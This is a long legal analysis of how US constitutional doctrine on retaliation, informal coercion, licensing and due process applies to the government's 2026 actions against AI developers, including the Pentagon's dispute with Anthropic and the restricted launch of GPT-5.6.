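Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin took to mean covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which gave Katsas more room to include a supplier that builds its own limits into a model. Once Katsas decided that Anthropic's restrictions were a risk the law covered, the Pentagon had a lawful reason for its decision that did not depend on speech. Lin had found the official reason legally inadequate and factually wrong, so retaliation was a more natural explanation.

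The judges were also reviewing different measures. Katsas had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors, for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis. Protecting military systems hardly explains why a company that supplies the army with boots should stop using Claude for its accounting.

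Katsas and Lin interpreted some of the same evidence differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas thought the question left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas also counted Claude's refusal of some tasks from government users against Anthropic. Lin described one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix.

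Katsas and Lin both used their timelines to argue that something Anthropic had done for years without punishment could not be the cause. Katsas applied this reasoning to Anthropic's public speech, and Lin applied it to Anthropic's insistence on its restrictions. Neither argument is conclusive, because both circumstances changed in February 2026. The Pentagon set a deadline for the first time, and Anthropic publicly criticised the Pentagon's position while the talks were still going on. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a criticism.

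In a case this close, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas found no causal link, so the burden never shifted to the government.

The judges also deferred to different degrees. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted a concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of the company might be enough. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's was no riskier than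 the others.

### Critics of both rulings

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. His objection is a good point about buying military software, because a commander needs to know beforehand what a system will do. But it justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do.

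Thomas Lee argues that AI companies should not have constitutional rights in government contracts. That is hard to reconcile with *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, although judges must also consider the government's interests as a customer. Even if AI companies should have less protection than Umbehr, Lee's argument applies only to companies that want the government's business, whereas a halt order restricts a developer's sales to everyone else.

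Lin's ruling is also open to a procedural objection. A judge who decides a case without a trial must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the losing side. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean public pressure. It could also mean insisting on contract terms, which is roughly how Katsas understood Hegseth's post. It is harder to say that the motive was beyond dispute when judges read the same words differently.

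CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. Both criticisms concern the statute, but they also affect the retaliation claim, because officials can more easily find a lawful reason to punish a critic when the statute lets them treat more conduct as a risk.

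Katsas's timeline also doesn't distinguish Anthropic's long record of general advocacy from its public criticism of the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic's complaint was more about the criticism, and officials may punish a company for embarrassing them even after tolerating its views on AI for years.

### Choosing a supplier and banning a product

Katsas concluded that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contractual relationship that it considered dangerous. That reasoning applies to the government as a customer, which can take its business elsewhere because it dislikes a supplier's terms. It does not extend to an order forbidding a developer to sell to anyone, which the government needs legal authority to issue.

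Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. They weigh its interest in running its own operations against the speaker's rights. This test is named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised school spending in a letter to a newspaper. Lin held that the test did not apply to Anthropic because the government had used its power over private companies as well as its power to choose contractors. A halt order goes beyond keeping or ending a contract, and the government's own lawyer agreed that the test does not cover actions that do so.

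Officials could still use part of Katsas's reasoning. Suppose a statute let an agency require developers to repair dangerous flaws, and a developer refused and published an essay explaining why. The agency could halt the model because of the refusal, and the essay would not protect the company. If the agency had no power to demand the repair, the refusal would be a much weaker reason for halting the model. Whether a developer can prove retaliation therefore depends partly on the limits of executive power.

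Lin's due process reasoning would help a developer under a halt order even more than it helped Anthropic, since losing the right to sell to the public is worse than losing the chance to compete for federal contracts. Katsas's due process ruling would help the government if a statute allowed it to act first in an urgent case and hear the company soon afterwards. But the law he applied specifies exactly when officials may delay notice, and the government might issue a halt order without such a law.

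### An order that names one company

Suppose a developer's chief executive testifies against a bill the administration supports. A week later the government orders the company's newest model off the market because it can write programs for breaking into computers. Three rival models do this about equally well in the government's own tests, but they stay on sale.

The testimony is protected and the ban does serious harm, so the case depends on the officials' motive. The timing helps the developer only a little, because AI executives talk about policy so often that almost any order will follow some public statement. The treatment of rivals is better evidence, because if all four models pose the same stated danger, that danger does not explain why officials acted against only one. Lin reasoned this way about Anthropic. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than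 other models, so the only remaining difference was a lack of "trust", which officials attributed largely to the company's public criticism.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of selective treatment in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas, organised a petition against the city manager, and police later arrested her for putting the petition in her own folder at a meeting. She searched ten years of local records and found nobody charged under the same law for anything similar. An appeals court wanted her to find someone who had done the same thing and not been arrested, but the Supreme Court said that was too strict. A developer would not have to find an identical model either, which matters because no two models have identical abilities.

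The government could give several reasons for halting one developer's model but not its rivals'. It may have learned about this model first, which would be believable if it then tested the others and acted on the results. The rivals may have better safeguards, so the models should be compared by what an attacker can do with each rather than by general ability. A rival's weights may already be public, so banning its model would achieve little. The developer named in the order may also have refused to make a fix that the others made. The developer could best rule out that last explanation by finding a rival that had also refused, but quietly, and was still allowed to sell its model.

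Officials can also use a developer's own words as evidence of a model's danger, such as an announcement that the model finds software flaws better than nearly any human. That is different from punishing the developer for opposing a bill. The Michael memo blurred the difference by treating hostile publicity as a sign that Anthropic might sabotage its software. Lin rejected that inference because nothing connected criticism with sabotage. If no connection were required, officials could treat any critic as a security risk.

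Retaliation is harder to prove when officials word an order carefully. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions against an executive order that had ended collective bargaining at many agencies. A document released with the order contained hostile remarks about the unions, but the order itself did not, and it gave a legitimate security reason. The court found that the President would have issued it regardless of the unions' speech. A halt order with neutral wording and a detailed technical report would be hard to challenge for the same reason. The June 2026 directive was issued during the Pentagon litigation and named only Anthropic's models, but the reported bypass gave Commerce a reason unrelated to the company's speech.

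If the developer in the example had said nothing in public, it would have no retaliation claim, however unfair the order looked. It could argue that singling it out violated its right to equal treatment under the law, but the government would need only a rational reason for the distinction. A developer that proves retaliation can get the order lifted, but the agency could issue a new one if it could show that this time it was acting because of the danger and would treat a silent company the same way.

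## Requests and threats in place of an order

The June 2026 directive was a written order that cited a statute, so Anthropic or a customer could challenge it in court. Two weeks later, officials got OpenAI to restrict its next model just by asking. The Constitution limits such a request only if it is really a threat.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent notices to a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it thought unfit for readers under 18. In the notices, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm withdrew the books, and four publishers sued.

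In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected, by eight votes to one, the state's claim that it had only given advice the wholesaler could ignore. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He treated the notices as a prior restraint, and a worse one than a formal ban because the publishers got no hearing and no judge reviewed the list. He left room for officials to advise a business in good faith on how to obey a valid law.

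*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this would be coercion if true, even though some NRA-endorsed policies did break state law. An offer of leniency can count as a threat because it implies enforcement if the listener refuses. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish its advocacy. Lower courts consider an official's wording and tone, the official's authority over the listener, how the listener understood the message, and whether it mentioned consequences.

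A month after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases much harder for third parties to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had to link a particular platform's restriction of their posts to a particular official and show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had begun removing such posts before most of their contacts with officials, and they often rejected officials' requests. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent warned that officials would learn from the two cases to apply pressure more subtly.

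### Executive Order 14409

The government was already influencing releases in spring 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal authority to refuse but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test it.

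President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It tells agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

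The 30-day period comes before the model's release to those partners, not its release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that cooperates fully could still wait much longer than a month for a general release.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it covers only that section of the order, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore turn to export controls ten days later without contradicting the text. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials forced a developer into the "voluntary" process, the developer could cite section 3(c) as evidence that the officials lacked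 authority, but could not sue for a breach of it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers stay out. Officials who want to close those gaps without new legislation have a reason to pressure developers that refuse to join.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model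 that day with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose directive against Anthropic was still in force.

OpenAI launched the model on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that, at the government's request, the company was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list is milder than having officials approve each name, and the difference matters legally because approval would let the government decide who gets the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports Altman's version, reporting that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners.

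OpenAI complied but objected, saying this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government now runs a secret system of regulation and has never named a legal basis for it. The founder of Legion LegalTech, the company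 that had sued over Fable 5, filed a sworn statement in support.

The suit has not led to the framework's release. The government agreed in September to process a narrower request, but on October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to supply, and found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May on the question of the framework's legal authority, and it is withholding that draft partly as legal advice.

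The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption that covers only properly classified information. But according to the complaint, a White House official told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified and that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified it since, or parts of it may draw on the classified tests, and a judge will probably want to know which.

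Even without the records, the index shows that the practice continued after GPT-5.6 and that somebody in government was clearing customers well after the framework was complete. It lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated from June 25 to September 17, which Bot Mutiny describes as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model.

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the process for GPT-5.6, the accord does not give officials a say in who may use a model. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the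 accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

### The case that this is licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise argues that the June 2 order in practice set up an involuntary system of advance approval, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

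Their argument depends on what a developer can expect if it refuses. Lutnick had just shown that Commerce could take a leading product off the market in an evening. A developer planning a launch that month could understand the risk of refusing without an official stating it, as Silverstein could when the policeman called. Government contracts add to the pressure. Thezvi quotes the procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman, who thinks agencies can get much of what a licensing law would give them by making cooperation a condition of federal business.

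If this is licensing, it lacks nearly everything the Supreme Court requires of a licence for speech. Nobody outside the process knows the standard for approval, no published deadline binds the officials, and they don't have to go to a judge, which the *Freedman* safeguards would require. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that even the range of models the framework covers is unclear. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials with such discretion can block a developer's revenue to demand concessions, some of which could be about what the model may say.

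### The case that this is cooperation

The government's defenders can point out that asking is lawful. Officials need a statute to forbid a release, but hardly any authority to request a delay, and they know things about foreign hackers that OpenAI does not. Developers may also want the government's help in testing a model, or someone to share the blame if it causes harm. As Just Security observes of the June order, industries often agree to voluntary rules out of self-interest.

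OpenAI's conduct fits this account reasonably well. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It also gave its own safety reason for a phased launch. GPT-5.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for critical hacking ability, but OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners before any official ordered it to.

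Whether the government coerced a company probably depends on the arrangement. The accord and the May testing agreements look like cooperation, since no evidence has emerged that officials threatened anyone to get them. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to coercion. The polite wording and the lack of an explicit threat in the public record weigh against coercion under the *Vullo* factors, but Lutnick had power over OpenAI's exports and was using that power against a competitor. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best route to a broad release. That could mean it made a sensible compromise or that it saw no real choice, and a court would need the private messages to tell which.

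Even a proven threat might not violate the First Amendment. speechmap argues that the law on coercion fits these events badly because it concerns pressure aimed at expression, and officials were worried about hacking. The objection has force, since Vullo was allegedly trying to weaken a political group. But making a restriction informal does not improve its legal position. If a formal order against the same model would be content-based, a threat with the same aim should face the same scrutiny. If the order would be a valid rule about a dangerous tool, the main problem with the threat is that officials lack statutory authority.

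### Who can sue when the developer has agreed

A developer that gave in to a threat can still sue, because agreement under coercion is not consent. It would have to explain away its own public statements, though, and OpenAI has called its decision voluntary. It would also be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

*Bantam Books* shows that someone other than the party that gave in to the government may sue. The wholesaler had complied and had little reason to fight over a few titles, so the Court let the publishers sue. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is a customer that lost access. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Losing such a right is a much more definite injury than harm to a general interest in better chatbots. The contract also helps with a First Amendment claim,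 because *Murthy* held that wanting to hear censored speech is not enough to sue and required a concrete connection between listener and speaker. A paying customer has a stronger claim to that connection than a member of the public who might have tried the model later.

Causation is harder to prove when the government makes a request than when it issues an order. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, nobody doubted that the directive was the reason. A company that could not get GPT-5.6 in June would have to show that OpenAI would have served it if officials had not intervened. OpenAI's admission that it limited the launch at the government's request is better evidence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. But OpenAI might have staggered the launch anyway, so the best plaintiff would be a customer that officials removed from OpenAI's own list, though that customer may not know it was ever on it.

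The customer would need the withheld messages to laboratories as evidence. A judge in an ordinary lawsuit can order the government to hand over records that the Freedom of Information Act exempts, although officials could claim that some are state secrets. But the customer would first have to allege enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and without the records it would have to rely on leaks and company blog posts.

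Even a customer with good evidence could struggle to get a remedy. A preview that lasts a few weeks will usually end before a judge rules. Under *Murthy*, the customer must show a real prospect of future harm, and could try to do so with the messages that continued into September. Compensation is unlikely because the federal statute that the NRA used against Vullo applies to state officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Even under that statute, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

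A rival developer outside the framework has a weaker case until officials ask it for something. It could try to sue immediately, as the newspaper in Lakewood did without applying for a permit. But that newspaper faced a written requirement, while the developer would have to prove that a framework it has not seen is compulsory in practice.

### Safeguards as the price of a model's return

Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter filter on cybersecurity requests. A less capable model answers the requests it blocks, which at first included some routine programming. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, according to speechmap, which found no public record of what officials demanded. Speechmap argues that Anthropic's filters changed from a product decision in early June to regulation by July, because the company could hardly loosen them after seeing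 what Commerce did when it thought a safeguard was inadequate.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition 6–2. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to dictate the groups' own beliefs. A developer seeking to release a halted model is in a stronger position than those groups, because it wants permission to sell its own product rather than public money.

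If Congress let an agency ban a model that helps attackers, the agency could surely allow its release on the condition that it include a filter. The Supreme Court has considered this kind of bargain in property law. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to rebuild a beach house, and officials demanded a public path across the land in return for a permit. The Court rejected the condition because the commission's stated concern was the view from the road, which a path along the beach did nothing to protect.

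The Court has not turned that test into a general rule for speech, but its logic is useful here. A filter against hacking requests matches the reason Lutnick gave for suspending Fable 5. A demand that the model stop criticising tariffs would not, and would be unconstitutional whatever the agency's powers. Even so, the filter may block more lawful programming than the danger justifies. And if Commerce had no authority to suspend hosted access, it was demanding a concession from Anthropic in exchange for lifting a suspension it had no right to impose.

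Outsiders also cannot tell which safeguards officials demanded. Fable 5 had biology filters from the start, and the government's testers reviewed all of its safeguards. Speechmap points out that officials may have asked for nothing on biology, or may have insisted on filters that Anthropic already had, and that the public record would look the same either way. A user who objects to a refusal about vaccines therefore cannot show that any official caused it, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost for the same reason.

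### Trading away a First Amendment claim

Commerce might offer to lift a halt order if the developer promises not to sue. People can waive constitutional rights, but judges want clear evidence that they did so knowingly and freely. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), a New Hampshire prosecutor dropped a witness-tampering charge against Bernard Rumery in return for Rumery's promise not to sue the town over his arrest. The Supreme Court enforced the promise 5–4. Rumery was an experienced businessman who had considered the agreement for three days, and his own lawyer had drafted it. The prosecutor also had a legitimate reason for the deal, which was to spare the victim of a sexual assault from testifying.

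A large developer has lawyers, so it could not easily claim that it misunderstood an agreement to give up legal challenges. But it could argue that it signed under duress while losing customers every day, and that officials wanted the promise only to avoid a ruling on their powers. A court would probably be more willing to enforce a release of claims over one past suspension than a promise never to challenge an order against any future model.

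A developer's promise to keep quiet about the negotiations might not be enforceable either. Baltimore agreed to pay Ashley Overbey $63,000 to settle a claim of police brutality, then withheld half because she had answered hostile comments about her case online. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce her promise of silence because the public's interest in hearing about police misconduct outweighed the city's reasons for wanting her silence. A developer could make the same argument for disclosing what officials demanded as a condition of release, except where the demands contained classified information that the developer had promised to protect.

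Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have given such a waiver. Anthropic accepted a filter and did not sue, but not suing over one order does not waive the right to challenge the next. Even if Anthropic had signed a waiver, its customers could still sue, because a developer can waive only its own claims.

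## Notice, reasons and a hearing

A developer that loses its arguments about statutory power and free speech can still object to how officials halted its model's release. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause protects companies as well as people. A court first asks whether the government deprived the developer of liberty or property. If it did, the court decides what procedure the developer should have received and when.

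### What the developer stands to lose

A developer can most easily claim a property interest in a model already on sale, because it owns the weights and has contracts with paying customers, and a halt order makes both worth far less. Commerce could answer that Anthropic still owned Fable 5 after the June 2026 directive. It could also cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a dispute over rejected tea imports, in which the Supreme Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That makes it hard to claim a property interest in foreign sales, but it does not cover an order that also forbids domestic sales.

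A company can also claim a loss of liberty if the government harms its reputation and takes away a legal right at the same time, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Two rulings by the same judge, four days apart in August 2026, show how much the outcome depends on the company's argument. Both concerned the Pentagon's annual list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot get defence contracts. The drone maker DJI argued that its listing had largely shut it out of its business, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) because DJI still dominated the world market.

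Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, argued that its listing automatically barred it from certain federal contracts and grants. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) and did not require Hesai to name a contract it wanted. DJI faced the same bar but did not rely on it in its appeal. A developer with other models still on sale would probably also fail the test that DJI failed, so it should argue that the halt order removed a legal right its competitors still have.

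A developer's interest in an unreleased model is less certain. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise one before the model exists, though a developer that has already spent heavily might persuade a judge otherwise. A developer with a finished model differs from a foreign buyer of an American company, because it already owns the model before release. The government usually reviews such purchases before the deal closes, when the buyer's rights are still contingent, according to the law firm Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014). No federal statute requires permission to release a model, so an order blocking a launch takes away a freedom the developer already had.

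A developer that has only applied for a licence has a weak due process claim if the agency can refuse at its discretion. David Roth taught at a Wisconsin university on a one-year contract, which the university let lapse without giving a reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the university did not owe him a hearing, because hoping for another contract is not a "legitimate claim of entitlement". A developer would have a much stronger claim under a statute that told the agency to approve every model that passed certain tests. An agency can therefore weaken due process claims by keeping broad discretion. If the licence covers speech, though, that discretion creates a First Amendment problem, as the mayor's discretion did in Lakewood.

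Once the agency has granted a licence, the developer has something to lose. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and did not post security for the damage. A clergyman who drove between rural congregations said his accident was not his fault because a child had ridden her bicycle into his car. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state had to consider whether he might be at fault before it suspended his licence. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless the developer renews them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite right.

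### An order that takes effect within hours

Courts decide how much procedure is necessary using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the importance of what the person loses, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far extra steps would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those steps. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports, and he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court ruled against him. It thought the medical reports were generally reliable, and a person who won a later hearing received all the missed payments, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

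If an order like the June directive reached a developer on a Friday evening and took effect at once, the developer's loss would be large. Winning a later hearing would have made up for Eldridge's loss, but it would not make up for the developer's. The government does not normally repay lost sales, and customers who have rebuilt their software around a rival's model may not come back.

The risk of error is considerable because the decision depends on disputed technical facts, such as how dangerous the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was. From an evening's exchange of documents, officials could have learned which other models to test and that the order would in practice switch Fable 5 off for everyone, though they could not have settled how dangerous the bypass was. A full hearing with witnesses would add less, since the best evidence in such a dispute is written test results.

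The government's interest is in preventing attacks while it waits for a reply. That interest carries less weight the longer officials have known about the danger. According to David Sacks, they had already asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5, so they had time to put their evidence in writing. Providing a short statement of unclassified reasons and allowing a few hours to answer would be a small burden on the government. A court would probably accept a temporary halt on those terms but require more process before an indefinite one.

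### Acting first and hearing the company later

Sometimes officials cannot wait even a few hours for a hearing. Chicago food inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store had gone bad and demanded that the storage company hand them over to be destroyed. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy the poultry without holding a hearing first, because people might otherwise eat it. The company could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been wholesome.

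Mark and Scher rely on this case. They expect courts to let officials cancel a model's licence first in an emergency, because uncontrollable AI could do far more harm than diseased food. But the need for speed matters more than the size of the danger. Since a 2001 case about Iranian opposition groups, the D.C. Circuit has required officials who want to postpone notice to explain specifically how early notice would do harm, not merely invoke national security. The Supreme Court accepted such an explanation in 1974, when officials seized a yacht that someone could have sailed away. The Pentagon argued that Hesai might hide its ties to the Chinese government if warned, but the judges were not convinced, because the company's shares trade publicly and it already knew that officials were watching it.

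Unpublished weights are comparable to the yacht because a developer that learns of a coming ban could publish them before it takes effect, and no later order could undo that. The comparison fails for a hosted model, which the developer cannot put beyond the government's reach in the same way. To act without notice against a hosted model, officials would need evidence that somebody was about to misuse it, or that a warning would set off a rush to exploit it before the shutdown.

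If officials act before holding a hearing, the hearing has to follow promptly. New York suspended a racehorse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled for Barchi, because he could have served all of it before anyone decided whether he was at fault. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already found grounds to charge him with a crime. A halt order from a single department has no outside check like a grand jury's, and 90 days is a large part of a model's commercial life.

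The June directive set no date for a hearing, and Commerce lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. Daily talks during that period gave Anthropic a chance to make its case. Whether those talks would have satisfied a court depends partly on how much of the evidence officials showed the company.

### Access to the evidence

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had filed papers, answered questions and given officials a presentation, but it had never seen the evidence behind their objection.

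In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that due process required notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* explains that Ralls had protected property, worth about $6 million, because its rights had fully vested when the purchase closed. Its meetings with officials were not enough because Ralls could not address concerns it did not know about. Anthropic was better informed than Ralls because it knew about the reported bypass, but Commerce may also have relied on other evidence.

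Courts have been less demanding about the form of the hearing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises phone and internet carriers, has shut several Chinese state-owned companies out of the American market since 2019. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of China Telecom's authorisation, which the FCC had ordered after two rounds of written submissions and one of public comments. A year later two other carriers, Pacific Networks and ComNet, argued that they should have been allowed to question witnesses in person and demand documents. The D.C. Circuit found written submissions adequate, according to Midpage's *Pacific Networks Corp v FCC*. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld another revocation, with one judge dissenting.

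The FCC was still following this cautious practice in October 2025, when it asked subsidiaries of the Hong Kong carrier HKT to explain why it should not start proceedings to revoke their authority. A developer that gets a halt order on a Friday evening has far less opportunity to respond than these carriers did, even though a foreign government owned most of the carriers.

The Pentagon gave Hesai no such opportunity. It listed the company again in October 2024 on partly new evidence, and showed Hesai the file only after the decision was final. In 2025 a trial judge called any violation harmless because Hesai had not shown that it affected the outcome. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2026, reasoning that nobody could presume Hesai's reply would have had no effect. This rule would greatly help an AI developer, which would not have to prove that its reply would have changed officials' minds.

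### Classified evidence

Officials who halt a model may rely on intelligence about foreign hackers, or on the classified test of hacking abilities that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under *Ralls*, a developer has no right to see such material. The government usually shows it only to the judge, as Congress has expressly allowed in cases about the Pentagon's list.

Judges often rule without using secret evidence. The FCC had classified material on China Telecom but wrote that its findings did not depend on that material. The appeals court upheld the revocation without considering it, so a separate dispute over disclosing it became moot, according to JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company’s challenge to FCC revocation* (2022).

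A judge cannot avoid the secret evidence when the official reasons are themselves secret. In the Pentagon's report on DJI, officials blacked out every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The trial judge found support for that conclusion elsewhere in the public file. The D.C. Circuit sent that part of the case back because a court may not supply reasons for an agency. The trial judge may now read the secret version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

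For AI, the best compromise may be to show the evidence to lawyers and engineers with security clearances. A judge reading it alone could easily miss a technical mistake like the one Lin found in the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic. A developer can test its own model, so it can often answer claims about the model's behavior even if it can't see the government's results. It is much less able to answer secret intelligence about who plans to misuse the model.

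### Orders that do not say what would comply

Fair notice also means that people can tell what a rule forbids. A rule is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot work out how to obey it, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against Fox and ABC over a few swear words and several seconds of nudity, because the FCC tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

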